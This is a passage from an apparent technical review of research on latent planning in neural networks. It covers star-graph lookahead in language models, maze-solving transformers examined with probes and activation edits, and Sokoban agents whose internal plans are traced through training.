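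Xu and colleagues also found a gradual decline when they tested fine-tuned models on longer branches than those in their training graphs. Each model was nearly perfect up to the depth it had trained on. Beyond that, most got steadily worse instead of collapsing. Qwen3-32B, trained on five steps, stayed above chance at six to eight steps, and GPT-4o did so at least as far. Yet the same models learned nothing useful when trained directly on six-step graphs, so they could carry out a longer calculation than they could learn from final answers alone.

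In some of the mistakes on longer branches, the calculation stopped too early. A model often named a node that was on the correct branch but not next to the source, such as 22 instead of 40 in the example. Such answers made up 95 per cent of the errors of Qwen2.5-7B, the one model that did not beat chance even one step beyond its training depth. It was usually finding the right branch but failing to follow it to the end, which its accuracy alone does not show.

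### Evidence that the networks trace back from the target

To find out how the small transformer solved the task, Xu and colleagues examined its attention from the last input position, where it produces its answer. They calculated the share of attention on the list of connections that went to the correct branch. With k branches, evenly spread attention would give a share of 1/k. Networks that had failed at four steps had almost exactly this share, for example 0.34 with three branches and 0.20 with five. In networks that had succeeded with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/k. Their early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the source, as one would expect if the network were tracing the branch backwards.

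The successful network for two-branch graphs did not fit this pattern, because it spread its attention evenly. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch and, if that does not end at the target, picks the other by elimination. They did not intervene on the attention in any of these networks, so the evidence for backtracking is only correlational. Backtracking is consistent with the behaviour of the language models, though, because their early stops on the correct branch are hard to explain if they were following every branch outwards from the source.

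A control experiment tested whether the task itself was too hard. Xu and colleagues trained the models to write down the nodes from the target back to the answer, so that each node required only one lookup. The language models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at 20 steps. The small transformer also solved most of the graphs, including many with 20 steps.

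The researchers then trained the small transformer, over a series of rounds, to write down fewer and fewer of these nodes, until only the answer remained. On graphs with two branches, it ended up handling six steps without writing any of them down. The same architecture had failed at four steps when it trained on final answers from the beginning. It evidently had the capacity for a longer lookahead, at least on these narrow graphs, but ordinary training had not produced the weights for it. With more branches, the new method did not get it past three steps either.

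### How much of the jump belongs to the task

Fine-tuned models fall abruptly from near-perfect performance to chance, and the small transformer also learns abruptly. These results don't establish that a network either has latent planning or lacks it, because a star graph with a fixed depth gives no credit for a partial solution. A network that can get from 9 to 22 but no further can only guess whether the answer is 12, 40 or 18. Its accuracy is still one in three, and even a continuous measure such as the loss stays at the level of guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the choice of metric, but here the training signal itself is all-or-nothing.

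Bachmann and Nagarajan worked out what this could mean for learning. Suppose that finding the answer takes l operations in a row, and that the network has to pick each one from a set of C possibilities. If a single wrong operation makes the answer useless, training has to search among

C^l

combinations with nothing to tell it when it is getting close. With ten possibilities, that is 1,000 combinations for three operations, 10,000 for four and 100,000 for five. Under certain assumptions, they proved that learning time must grow at least in proportion to this number. Networks with a fixed training budget could then succeed at one depth and fail completely at the next, even though the difficulty had increased by the same factor at every step.

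Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would raise the ceiling much, though they acknowledge that they could not rule it out. One of their reasons is that the failures are so abrupt, but failures would also be abrupt if the amount of data needed grew exponentially. Their models also received very different amounts of training, with only 100 graphs for GPT-4o because of the expense, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of model size. However, Frydenlund's unmodified networks failed with two branches of four nodes each, despite training on 100 million newly generated graphs. Those networks had to write the whole route and could use the Clever Hans cheat, but their failure still makes it unlikely that moderately more training would be enough.

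Chance probably affected where each model stopped. At five steps, GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but not four, and Qwen3-32B solved only those with four and five. There is no obvious reason why four branches should be uniquely difficult for one model and among the easiest for the other. The share of successful training runs may change gradually even when each run either succeeds or fails, as Zhao and colleagues found for addition. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports such a split between runs on star graphs with five branches. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in any order instead of from left to right, solved the task with some random seeds and remained stuck with others. Ordinary next-token models stayed at about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. If Xu and colleagues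 had trained many copies of each model, the proportion that succeeded might have fallen smoothly from three steps to six.

The abrupt rise during training can also be interpreted in more than one way. Xu and colleagues tracked accuracy and loss at every update, but neither can measure a half-learned trace. They analysed attention only in networks that had finished training. In sparse parity and modular addition, researchers found steady changes inside the network during this kind of plateau. Finding out whether the star-graph networks also change steadily would require probing or patching them at checkpoints before the jump.

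### Training on a mixture of depths

If the fixed depth causes the sharp ceiling, the ceiling should disappear when a network can practise on easier cases. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with only six layers to name the next node on a route through more varied graphs with up to 41 nodes. In randomly generated graphs, the target was nearly always one or two steps away or easy to tell apart from the alternatives. Networks trained on these graphs did badly when they had to look further ahead, even at distances that occasionally appeared in training. The researchers therefore built a training set in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 steps was equally common and simple cues, such as a node's number of connections, didn't help. A network trained on this set was almost perfect at all of these depths.

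This suggests that the abrupt drop after a few steps comes from training on one depth at a time. A network that can already look four steps ahead has to repeat the same operation only once more to look five steps ahead, and training has rewarded it for solving the shorter cases throughout. But the comparison with Xu and colleagues is imperfect, because Saparov and colleagues used 883 million fresh examples and networks that, unlike ordinary language models, could attend to the whole input from every position. No experiment in these studies changed only the mixture of depths.

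A network trained on mixed depths of up to 12 steps could also solve problems that took 13 or 14, but it still failed on longer ones. Saparov and colleagues explained this limit with a mechanism they found by altering the attention and parts of the input and tracing which changes affected the answer. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. In principle, a set can double in size with every layer, much as in the construction by Ma and Sojoudi. But the trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because problems of up to 12 steps never required larger ones.

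Larger graphs were also harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger did not help. Bigger networks reached a plateau at a loss of about 1 sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how long they then took to find the solution. Training on mixed depths can thus extend the planning horizon without making learning reliable or removing the plateau that comes before success.

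### Predicting more than one node at a time

A small change in what the network has to predict can also turn failure into success. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several upcoming nodes at once, although the networks still wrote one node at a time when tested. On star graphs with two routes of five nodes, networks trained only to predict the next token never exceeded 50 per cent accuracy, however much data they received. Those trained to predict one additional node reached 100 per cent after training on 500,000 graphs.

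Huang and colleagues proved why this helps in a simplified two-layer transformer, on a graph with two branches of two nodes. The input ends with the target and then the source. From the source's position, the network has to predict the middle node of the route and, as its extra task, the target that follows it. The target is always one position back, so the extra task teaches the first layer to look one position back from every position. In the list of connections, the middle node comes just before the target, so the first layer stores the middle node at the target's position. The second layer then only has to find the target in that list and read out the stored node.

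Without the extra task, the training signal reaches the first layer only through the second, which is still untrained and gives every position equal weight. The middle node is somewhere in the list of connections but never in the position directly before the last one, so training pushes the first layer's attention away from that position, which is the opposite of what the solution requires. The proof fixes some weights and trains the layers one after the other, but the researchers saw a similar contrast in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five branches. The network trained with next-token prediction attended mainly to the source and scored 20 per cent on new graphs, while the one that predicted three nodes at once attended mainly to the target and scored 100 per cent.

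They also replaced the star with a small binary tree, in which the route forks at every node. The Clever Hans cheat does not work here, and each node on the route gives the network a decision to learn from. Ordinary next-token training now improved with more data or a larger network, though it still mostly lagged behind multi-token prediction. With the same training objective, changing the shape of the graph was enough to make performance improve gradually instead of staying at chance. However, the trees had only five nodes, and Huang and colleagues point out that a large network with enough data could memorize all the possible cases.

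Predicting further ahead helped more on some tasks than on others. On a logic puzzle that requires assigning true or false to seven variables so that 45 conditions hold, accuracy rose from 10 per cent with one predicted token to 28 per cent with two, 70 per cent with three and 87 per cent with seven. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 per cent.

*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher limit on star graphs than Xu and colleagues measured. Training on final answers again stopped working after two or three steps, but the same models reached 15 steps or more with a richer training signal.

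### Backward chaining through a tree

The architecture does impose limits of its own. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) examined them in unusual detail in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They used ordinary next-token prediction to train a six-layer transformer to write the route from the root of a random 16-node binary tree to one of its end points. After training on 150,000 trees, the network found the correct route in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones. The random trees contained routes of many lengths, and the remaining distance shrinks with every node the network writes, so the training data included short cases as well as long ones.

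The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer combines the two ends of each connection and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next node. Each later layer looks up the node one level above the current one and adds it to the path. Suppose the goal is 9 and its ancestors are 22, 40 and 7, with 7 as the root. The second layer finds 22, the third finds 40 and the fourth finds 7, which identifies 40 as the next step. With six layers, the network can make five such lookups, so it can trace back at most five levels with this mechanism.

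Brinkmann and colleagues tested the explanation with a causal intervention. If the third layer supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that have the same node in that position. They swapped the outputs of each layer's attention head between trees matched in this way. For routes of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before. For longer routes, it gave wrong answers with high confidence, so its last two layers must be doing something else on those routes.

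The network uses two other mechanisms for longer routes. First, it traces parts of the tree from nodes other than the goal and stores these fragments at input positions it does not otherwise need, such as commas. It can then join a fragment to the trace from the goal and cover several levels at once. Replacing the contents of these positions with those from another tree had no effect on routes of up to four steps, hardly any on routes of five and a considerable effect on longer ones. Second, when the fragments are not enough, the network follows a rule of thumb that requires looking only one step ahead. It raises the probability of moving to a neighbouring node that has further branches and lowers that of moving to a dead end.

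The step-by-step trace therefore has a sharp limit at five levels, but the network's accuracy does not collapse there, because stored fragments and a simple heuristic make up for much of what the trace cannot reach. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the network's method changes at that distance.

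## Networks trained to solve mazes

A star graph contains a single decision. A maze can contain many, and a network must also work out which squares connect before it can find a route. Researchers can therefore ask two separate questions about a maze solver: whether it represents the layout, and whether it uses the layout to work out later steps before it chooses the next one. Here is a small maze, with each square labelled by row and column:

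```
(0,0)---(0,1)   (0,2)
          |       |
(1,0)---(1,1)---(1,2)
  |               |
(2,0)---(2,1)   (2,2)
```

A transformer usually receives a maze as text, in the same format as a star graph:

```
(1,1) (1,2); (2,0) (1,0); (0,1) (0,0); (2,2) (1,2);
(1,0) (1,1); (2,1) (2,0); (1,1) (0,1); (0,2) (1,2);
start (0,0), target (2,1)
```

Each coordinate is one token, and the token for (1,1) does not indicate that this square is next to (1,2). The network has to write the shortest route one square at a time, here (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), and then a token that ends the route.

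The difficult square is (1,1), because (1,0) and (1,2) are both open and are the same straight-line distance from the target. A map, or representation of which squares connect, shows that both moves are legal but not which one leads to the target. Finding the right move requires lookahead, such as tracing back from (2,1) to (2,0) and then (1,0). If the network also stores the remaining squares on the route, it has a plan.

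### A map that forms during training

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained two transformers to predict the next token of such texts. The smaller one (hallway) had 1.2 million weights and was trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one (jirpy) had 9.6 million weights and was trained on mazes with forks. On new six-by-six mazes with forks, jirpy produced the exact correct route 82 per cent of the time. Its routes reached the target in 99 per cent of the mazes, but sometimes went through walls. It predicted the first move correctly in 87 per cent of cases and a randomly selected token of the route in 98 per cent, so here too the first move was the hardest part.

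The researchers then trained a linear probe for every square and direction to predict whether there was a wall. The probes used only the activations at the last token before the route. In jirpy, the probes worked best at the second of 12 layers, where they could reconstruct most of the maze. Later layers gave increasing weight to neighbouring squares that the walls did not block.

To find out when this map formed, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained new probes at a series of checkpoints. Hallway never developed a clear linear map. Jirpy did, and its probe accuracy improved most when its performance on unseen mazes was improving most sharply, although neither is a measure of planning. They called these changes "grokking-like" but did not state how many training steps a change took or test whether it would look as sharp on another measure.

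The researchers called the evidence that the map helps the network solve mazes "suggestive but incomplete". They also compared many other transformers. Probes could recover a map from the very best, but not from some others that also did well.

### Editing the map

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) provided causal evidence a year later in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their two transformers, Stan and Terry, had about 19 million weights each and solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. In the first layer, some attention heads gather information about the two squares of a connection at the semicolon that follows them. To isolate what the heads store there, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found one feature for each connection in Terry and two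 in Stan, one specific to the connection and one active for all connections.

Spies and colleagues added a connection to the represented maze by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. When an edit worked, the network wrote the correct route for the altered maze, although the text still described the original. They tested each connection on 200 mazes, and adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35 per cent of cases. Removals never succeeded, because the removal tests used mazes with more connections than Stan could handle as input.

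These edits show that the networks use a map. They are weaker evidence of a plan, because changing a connection changes both the represented layout and the correct route. Later layers must somehow compute the route from the layout, and the edits do not show how. A test for a plan would change only the represented route and keep the map the same.

### Finding the way without a plan

A network can navigate surprisingly well with a map and a sense of direction. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. The transformer receives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. Vafa and colleagues had earlier tried to reconstruct its map from its outputs, got a map full of impossible streets, and concluded that it had not learned the real layout.

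Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in the network's activations, from which they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten. When they edited the position represented in the activations, the network usually made the move that suited the new position. It made illegal turns mainly because its representation of its position became inaccurate on unusual routes.

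The network chooses among legal turns using what the researchers call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When the researchers fixed the compass to one direction, the simulated taxi headed that way for the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal, but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A compass is not a plan because it contains no sequence of turns, and a network can follow a compass without computing any future step.

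They also tracked a smaller version of the network through one training run:

| Training steps | Legal moves exactly right | Compass error | Intersections identified at least 50% of the time | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Rides with no illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 20.4% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 43.5% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
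| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 80.4% | 21.8% | – |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 96.6% | 40.4% | – |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 99.6% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 100% | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 100% | 99.6% | 95.0% |

Legal moves and the compass came first, and reliable position tracking came later. The score for legal moves rose from 2.5 to 86.8 per cent in less than half a per cent of the run. That rise would look vertical on a plot of the whole run, but the closely spaced early checkpoints show that the score passed through intermediate values. The onset of position tracking depends on the threshold, since the network could identify most intersections at least half the time by 3,000 steps, but at least 90 per cent of the time only by 10,000. The average accuracy behind both columns rose more evenly, from 3 per cent at 200 steps to 51 at 1,500, 83 at 5,000 and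 98 at 30,000. Complete rides lagged behind because a single illegal turn makes the whole ride invalid.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) also suggests that choices in a maze can depend on something simpler than a route. It examines a reinforcement-learning agent that had learned from rewards to find cheese in the top-right corner of mazes. Most of the results concern the agent's goals. For example, the researchers found 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position, and they could often redirect the agent by changing a single activation.

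One result that does bear on lookahead comes from about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese, which had been moved, and the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that compared only the lengths of planned routes would ignore straight-line distance. The maze agent might still plan a route after choosing a goal, but Mini and colleagues did not test this.

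*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tested this more directly in a transformer that navigates grids and branching mazes using a record of earlier exploration. If the transformer traced a route before moving, it would need its memories of the places along the way. The researchers blocked its attention to those memories one at a time and concluded that it did not rely on planning a path from its current position to the goal.

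Models can also score highly on mazes by searching for a path in writing, which is not latent planning. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models that solve pictures of mazes translate the picture into a grid of text and then enumerate paths in words, sometimes over thousands of tokens.

### A draft of the whole route

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, came closer to finding a route represented inside a network. Their 27-million-weight network processes a 30-by-30 maze in up to 16 steps and marks the entire route on the grid. It carries two internal states from step to step, one updated more often than the other. When the researchers replaced the frequently updated state with one from another maze, the share of valid routes fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onward. Replacing the other state had little effect until the final readout.

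The frequently updated state therefore seems to hold a draft of the route, which would count as a plan. However, these figures measure how often the patch ruined a route, and the network could need a state to draw a route even if that state doesn't list the route's squares. Probes could decode facts about the route from both states, including whether it connected the start to the target. But erasing the directions the probes found did no more damage than erasing random ones, so the probes had not located the mechanism.

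The draft route appears early in the computation. Rodrigues and Kang found that routes largely stabilized after the first update, whereas on Sudoku the same kind of network kept improving its answer over all 16 rounds. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that successful maze runs nearly always found the solution in the first few rounds.

### Predicting steps forwards and backwards

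The training objective matters in mazes as it does on star graphs. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, compared next-token prediction with an objective that hides a random share of the tokens and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. The network must then predict squares several steps ahead, and also squares that come before the ones it can see. At test time, both kinds of network wrote one square at a time. With 8 million weights and 100,000 training mazes, they found the following shares of complete routes:

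| Maze size | Next-token prediction | Forwards and backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 × 10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15 × 15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20 × 20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30 × 30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

On 10-by-10 mazes, the next-token networks got 46.0 per cent of individual tokens right and 45.2 per cent of whole routes, so their steps were not independently right or wrong. The failed routes must usually have gone wrong near the start, putting nearly every later square out of place. Scoring by token instead of by whole route therefore does little to make the result look more gradual.

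In other maze solvers, the gap between accuracy on moves and accuracy on full routes is wider. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent network for 39-by-39 mazes that predicted 96.3 per cent of moves correctly but only 61.6 per cent of full routes. An earlier design scored 88.8 per cent on moves and 37.4 per cent on routes, so the newer network gained 7.5 points on moves and 24.2 on routes.

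Larger networks were more accurate under both training objectives. On 20-by-20 mazes, forwards-and-backwards training produced 85 per cent accuracy with 3 million weights and 100 per cent with 8 million. Increasing the next-token network from 3 million to 25 million weights improved its accuracy by only 43 per cent in relative terms. The results cover too few sizes to show whether the ability jumps somewhere between them.

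Nolte and colleagues also tested their network on a second kind of maze and compared it with next-token results from Lehnert and colleagues. On 30-by-30 grids, their network with 8 million weights found 85.5 per cent of routes, while a next-token network with 175 million found 19.3 per cent. The larger network found 70.2 per cent when its training text included the steps of a search algorithm.

On 10-by-10 mazes, the next-token networks passed 40 per cent accuracy before the other networks did, then stalled at about 46 per cent while continuing to improve on their training mazes, so slower learning alone does not explain their worse results. More varied data might have helped them, since jirpy trained on 5 million mazes, though these were much smaller. The two training methods also used different architectures, but next-token training did even worse with the architecture used for the other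 method. Nolte and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results show better route-finding but not whether the networks represent a plan.

### Jumps in behaviour and in pixels

Other studies of navigating networks during training have found both stages and steady improvement. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to take the shortest path to cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, fell sharply, while an estimate of the policy's complexity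 rose. The agent's behaviour changed suddenly, but a sense of direction could explain each stage without planning, so these changes are not evidence that planning appeared suddenly.

Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network to turn a picture of a maze into the same picture with the route in red. Over 100 passes through the training data, the loss fell without a sudden break. By the tenth pass the walls were sharp, but the routes were still in fragments, which joined up later. The abrupt change Medeiros reports happens while the trained network solves a single maze. As the network transforms the picture from t = 0 to t = 1, none of the route appears up to t = 0.68, about 25 per cent is visible at 0.70, and 99.6 per cent at 0.72. Medeiros compares this change to a "eureka" moment. Its timing was identical in all 20 mazes.

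There is probably a simpler explanation. The training procedure teaches the network to follow a straight line between the two pictures,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

where x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ the solved one. Every pixel on the route then changes from white to red at the same steady rate. If a pixel counts as part of the route only once it is red enough, all of them will pass that threshold together, at the same t in every maze. Medeiros also noticed faint pink along the route before t = 0.3. The network had apparently begun to mark the whole route by then, long before the measure registered any of it.

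## Sokoban agents examined during training

Researchers have followed a plan inside a network through training, which the maze experiments did not do; those followed maps, compasses and drawn routes. The network belonged to an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The usual research version has an eight-by-eight board with some internal walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way, and the player cannot pull boxes.

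Some mistakes are therefore permanent. To push a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand on its far side, which is inside the wall, so a box in a corner can never move again. Even a push that puts a box on a target can lose the game. In this invented level, A is the agent, each B is a box and each T is a target:

```
############
#    #######
#  ABT   BT#
#    #######
#    #######
############
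```

If the agent pushes the nearer box to the right, it gets an immediate reward, but the box blocks the corridor and permanently cuts off the other box. Pushing the nearer box further in only jams it against the other one. The agent has to walk around the nearer box, push it down, go through the corridor to deal with the other box, and then come back, so its first push depends on what is at the far end of the corridor.

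### An agent that repeats its computation

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the agent that most later work examines. It learned from rewards alone. The researchers gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. The network has three layers, and each layer keeps a set of activations for every square of the board, which it updates mainly from the activations of neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times:

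s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board, s_{t−1} is the state left over from the previous move, and f is one run through the three layers, called a tick. Because the state carries over, researchers can give the agent a thinking step by showing it the same board again without letting it move, which adds three ticks.

After a billion moves of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels. An agent with a built-in way of simulating future moves solved 84 per cent, and one modelled on a planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. The first agent also learned quickly, reaching 80 per cent after 20 million moves, when none of the alternatives was above 25 per cent. Thinking steps helped it solve more levels. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so their results do not show how the agent solved the levels.

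### A plan in the form of a map

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of this type. They trained it on 250 million transitions, or moves, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for every square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
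- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square.

Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. In the level above, the correct box label for the nearer box's square is "down". After the agent makes that push, the label changes to "right", because the agent will later bring the box back and push it onto the target.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each label from a layer's 32 activations for that square. In the last layer, the probes had average F1 scores of 85 out of 100 for the agent's movements and 87 for the boxes'. Probes that received the contents of the square instead of the activations scored 23 and 25. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for the whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

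The plan therefore resembles a map more than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead, and the probes did only slightly better with the agent's activations than with the raw board. Following the arrows gives the sequence of pushes for each box, but the order in which the agent will handle the boxes is much harder to read off.

To test whether the agent uses the map, they built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random directions of similar size. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

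| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result in the last layer is more convincing than the agent result, although its success rate is lower. Random changes almost never sent a box the long way round, but their effect on the agent's route varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some random directions must have diverted the agent often, perhaps just by disrupting the short route.

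Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) ran a harder test on ordinary levels in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a version of the study by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues discussed earlier. As mentioned earlier, edits to the box arrows succeeded 49 per cent of the time on average, and edits to the agent's arrows 7 per cent. These rates rise to 82.5 and 21 per cent if an edit only has to work for one of the alternative directions in a given situation. The 21 per cent for the agent's arrows is still far below the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues achieved. The levels probably explain much of the difference, because the agent first had to walk to the boxes in Bush and colleagues' handcrafted levels, so its own route mattered, whereas in ordinary play the plan for the boxes largely determines where it must go.

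In the same study, at least 90 per cent of box moves were readable in the network's plan 50 steps before they happened, although the median solution in the training levels takes only 30 steps. Many of those 50 steps are spent walking between boxes, so the plan covers considerably fewer than 50 pushes. A conventional network with no memory from one move to the next had to compute its plan from scratch before every move, yet about 80 per cent of its box moves were predictable at the same distance. Evidently, a network can plan far ahead without the recurrent design, but it needs that design to benefit from thinking steps.

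### What happens during thinking steps

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 levels and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan became steadily more accurate. To find out whether the agent was using the time to look further ahead, they built levels like the one above with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares (one sentence in the paper gives the second length as 4, evidently a misprint). There were 80 levels of each length. The number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them rose with the length of the corridor:

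| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The agent thus needed about one more thinking step for every four additional squares. The researchers drew its plans in several of the longest levels. At first, the agent planned to push the nearer box straight onto the target. Meanwhile, a route grew backwards from the box at the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the nearer box and pushed that box out of the way.

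An intervention by Bush and colleagues supports this interpretation. They used a similar set of 200 levels, all of which the agent failed without thinking steps. They added a single arrow at the entrance, representing the agent stepping into the corridor, as if the backward route had already reached that square. When they did this in the second layer, the agent usually solved the level. The lookahead in these levels therefore grows gradually from tick to tick, but the choice of the first push changes abruptly when the route reaches a particular square. Recording only that choice would miss the gradual growth before it.

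### The first 50 million transitions

Bush and colleagues also examined how the plan developed during training. They saved the agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million of its 250 million, and trained new probes for each checkpoint because the correct labels depend on how the agent plays at that point. The representations of the agent's and the boxes' movements mostly formed during this period. At 50 million transitions, the probes still scored somewhat lower than on the finished agent, so the representations must have improved slightly over the remaining 200 million.

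At every checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent normally failed but solved when given five thinking steps. This count tended to be higher at checkpoints with higher probe scores, for all three layers. The agent began to benefit reliably from the thinking steps only once its representations were fairly well developed.

This delay could arise partly because a level counts as solved only when all four boxes are on targets. If the routes improved steadily, the benefit could therefore be small at first and large later.

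A correlation across checkpoints is also fairly weak evidence that the plan causes the benefit, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training. An untrained agent wanders about, so its future movements are hard to predict from any activations, and probe scores can rise simply because its play becomes more regular. Bush and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring how much the plan improved between the 1st and the 15th tick of thinking time. This improvement also appeared early, and it was larger at the checkpoints where thinking steps helped the agent solve more levels. That is closer to what one would expect if the agent were using the time to plan, but it is still a correlation. Bush and colleagues intervened only on the finished agent, so nobody knows whether the early plans already controlled its behaviour.

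The checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly how sudden the onset was. They are one million transitions apart, which is only 0.4 per cent of the training run. But the agent learned from batches of 16 sequences of 20 transitions, so its weights were updated about 3,000 times between checkpoints. If planning had formed within a few hundred updates, it would be missing at one checkpoint and present at the next. If it had taken ten million transitions, about ten checkpoints would have intermediate scores. Bush and colleagues describe the representations as becoming increasingly well developed over the period, which suggests growth over several checkpoints. Their data can rule out a build-up spread evenly over the whole run, but not short jumps between checkpoints.

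All of these checkpoints come from one agent. The researchers repeated their probes with five random seeds, which shows the measurements are stable, but they did not repeat the training. Zhao and colleagues found that identical networks can differ in whether they acquire an ability at all, so another Sokoban agent might learn to plan much earlier or later, or in several jumps.

### A longer training run

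Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained their agent for two billion steps and tracked how much eight thinking steps raised its success rate. A strong benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels, it grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then stabilized, while on medium levels it slowly declined.

The agent's ordinary performance improved for much longer. Without thinking steps, it solved the following shares of levels:

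| Training steps | Ordinary test levels | Medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

Most of the benefit from thinking steps was therefore in place when the agent still failed more than half of the medium levels. The benefit on these levels later declined because the agent improved and left fewer failures for extra time to correct, so the decline does not show that it was losing its ability to plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent had also learned to give itself time when it needed it.

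Their evidence for this is a behaviour they call pacing, in which the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to take six thinking steps first removes about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent's next 30 or more moves were identical in at least 60 per cent of levels. The plan was also worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster during circles. On hard levels, its F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times.

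The finished agent solved 76.6 per cent of medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3 per cent with six. The extra steps let it solve another 6.9 per cent of all medium levels, but it failed 2.2 per cent that it had solved without them. In the newly solved levels, the agent took longer to place its first three boxes but placed the last one sooner. Without the extra steps, it had apparently rushed to put the easy boxes on targets and blocked the others, as in the corridor example.

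Measured in transitions, the two training studies agree fairly well on when the benefit appears. It is present within 50 million transitions in one and 70 million in the other. But the first figure is a fifth of the shorter run and the second is 3.5 per cent of the longer one, so a similar onset would look much steeper in a plot of the entire longer run. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained five copies of the agent and reported that success rates in their implementation oscillated considerably during training. But they based their main analysis on a selected copy, so the typical course of the thinking benefit across runs remains unknown.

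### How the plan spreads across the board

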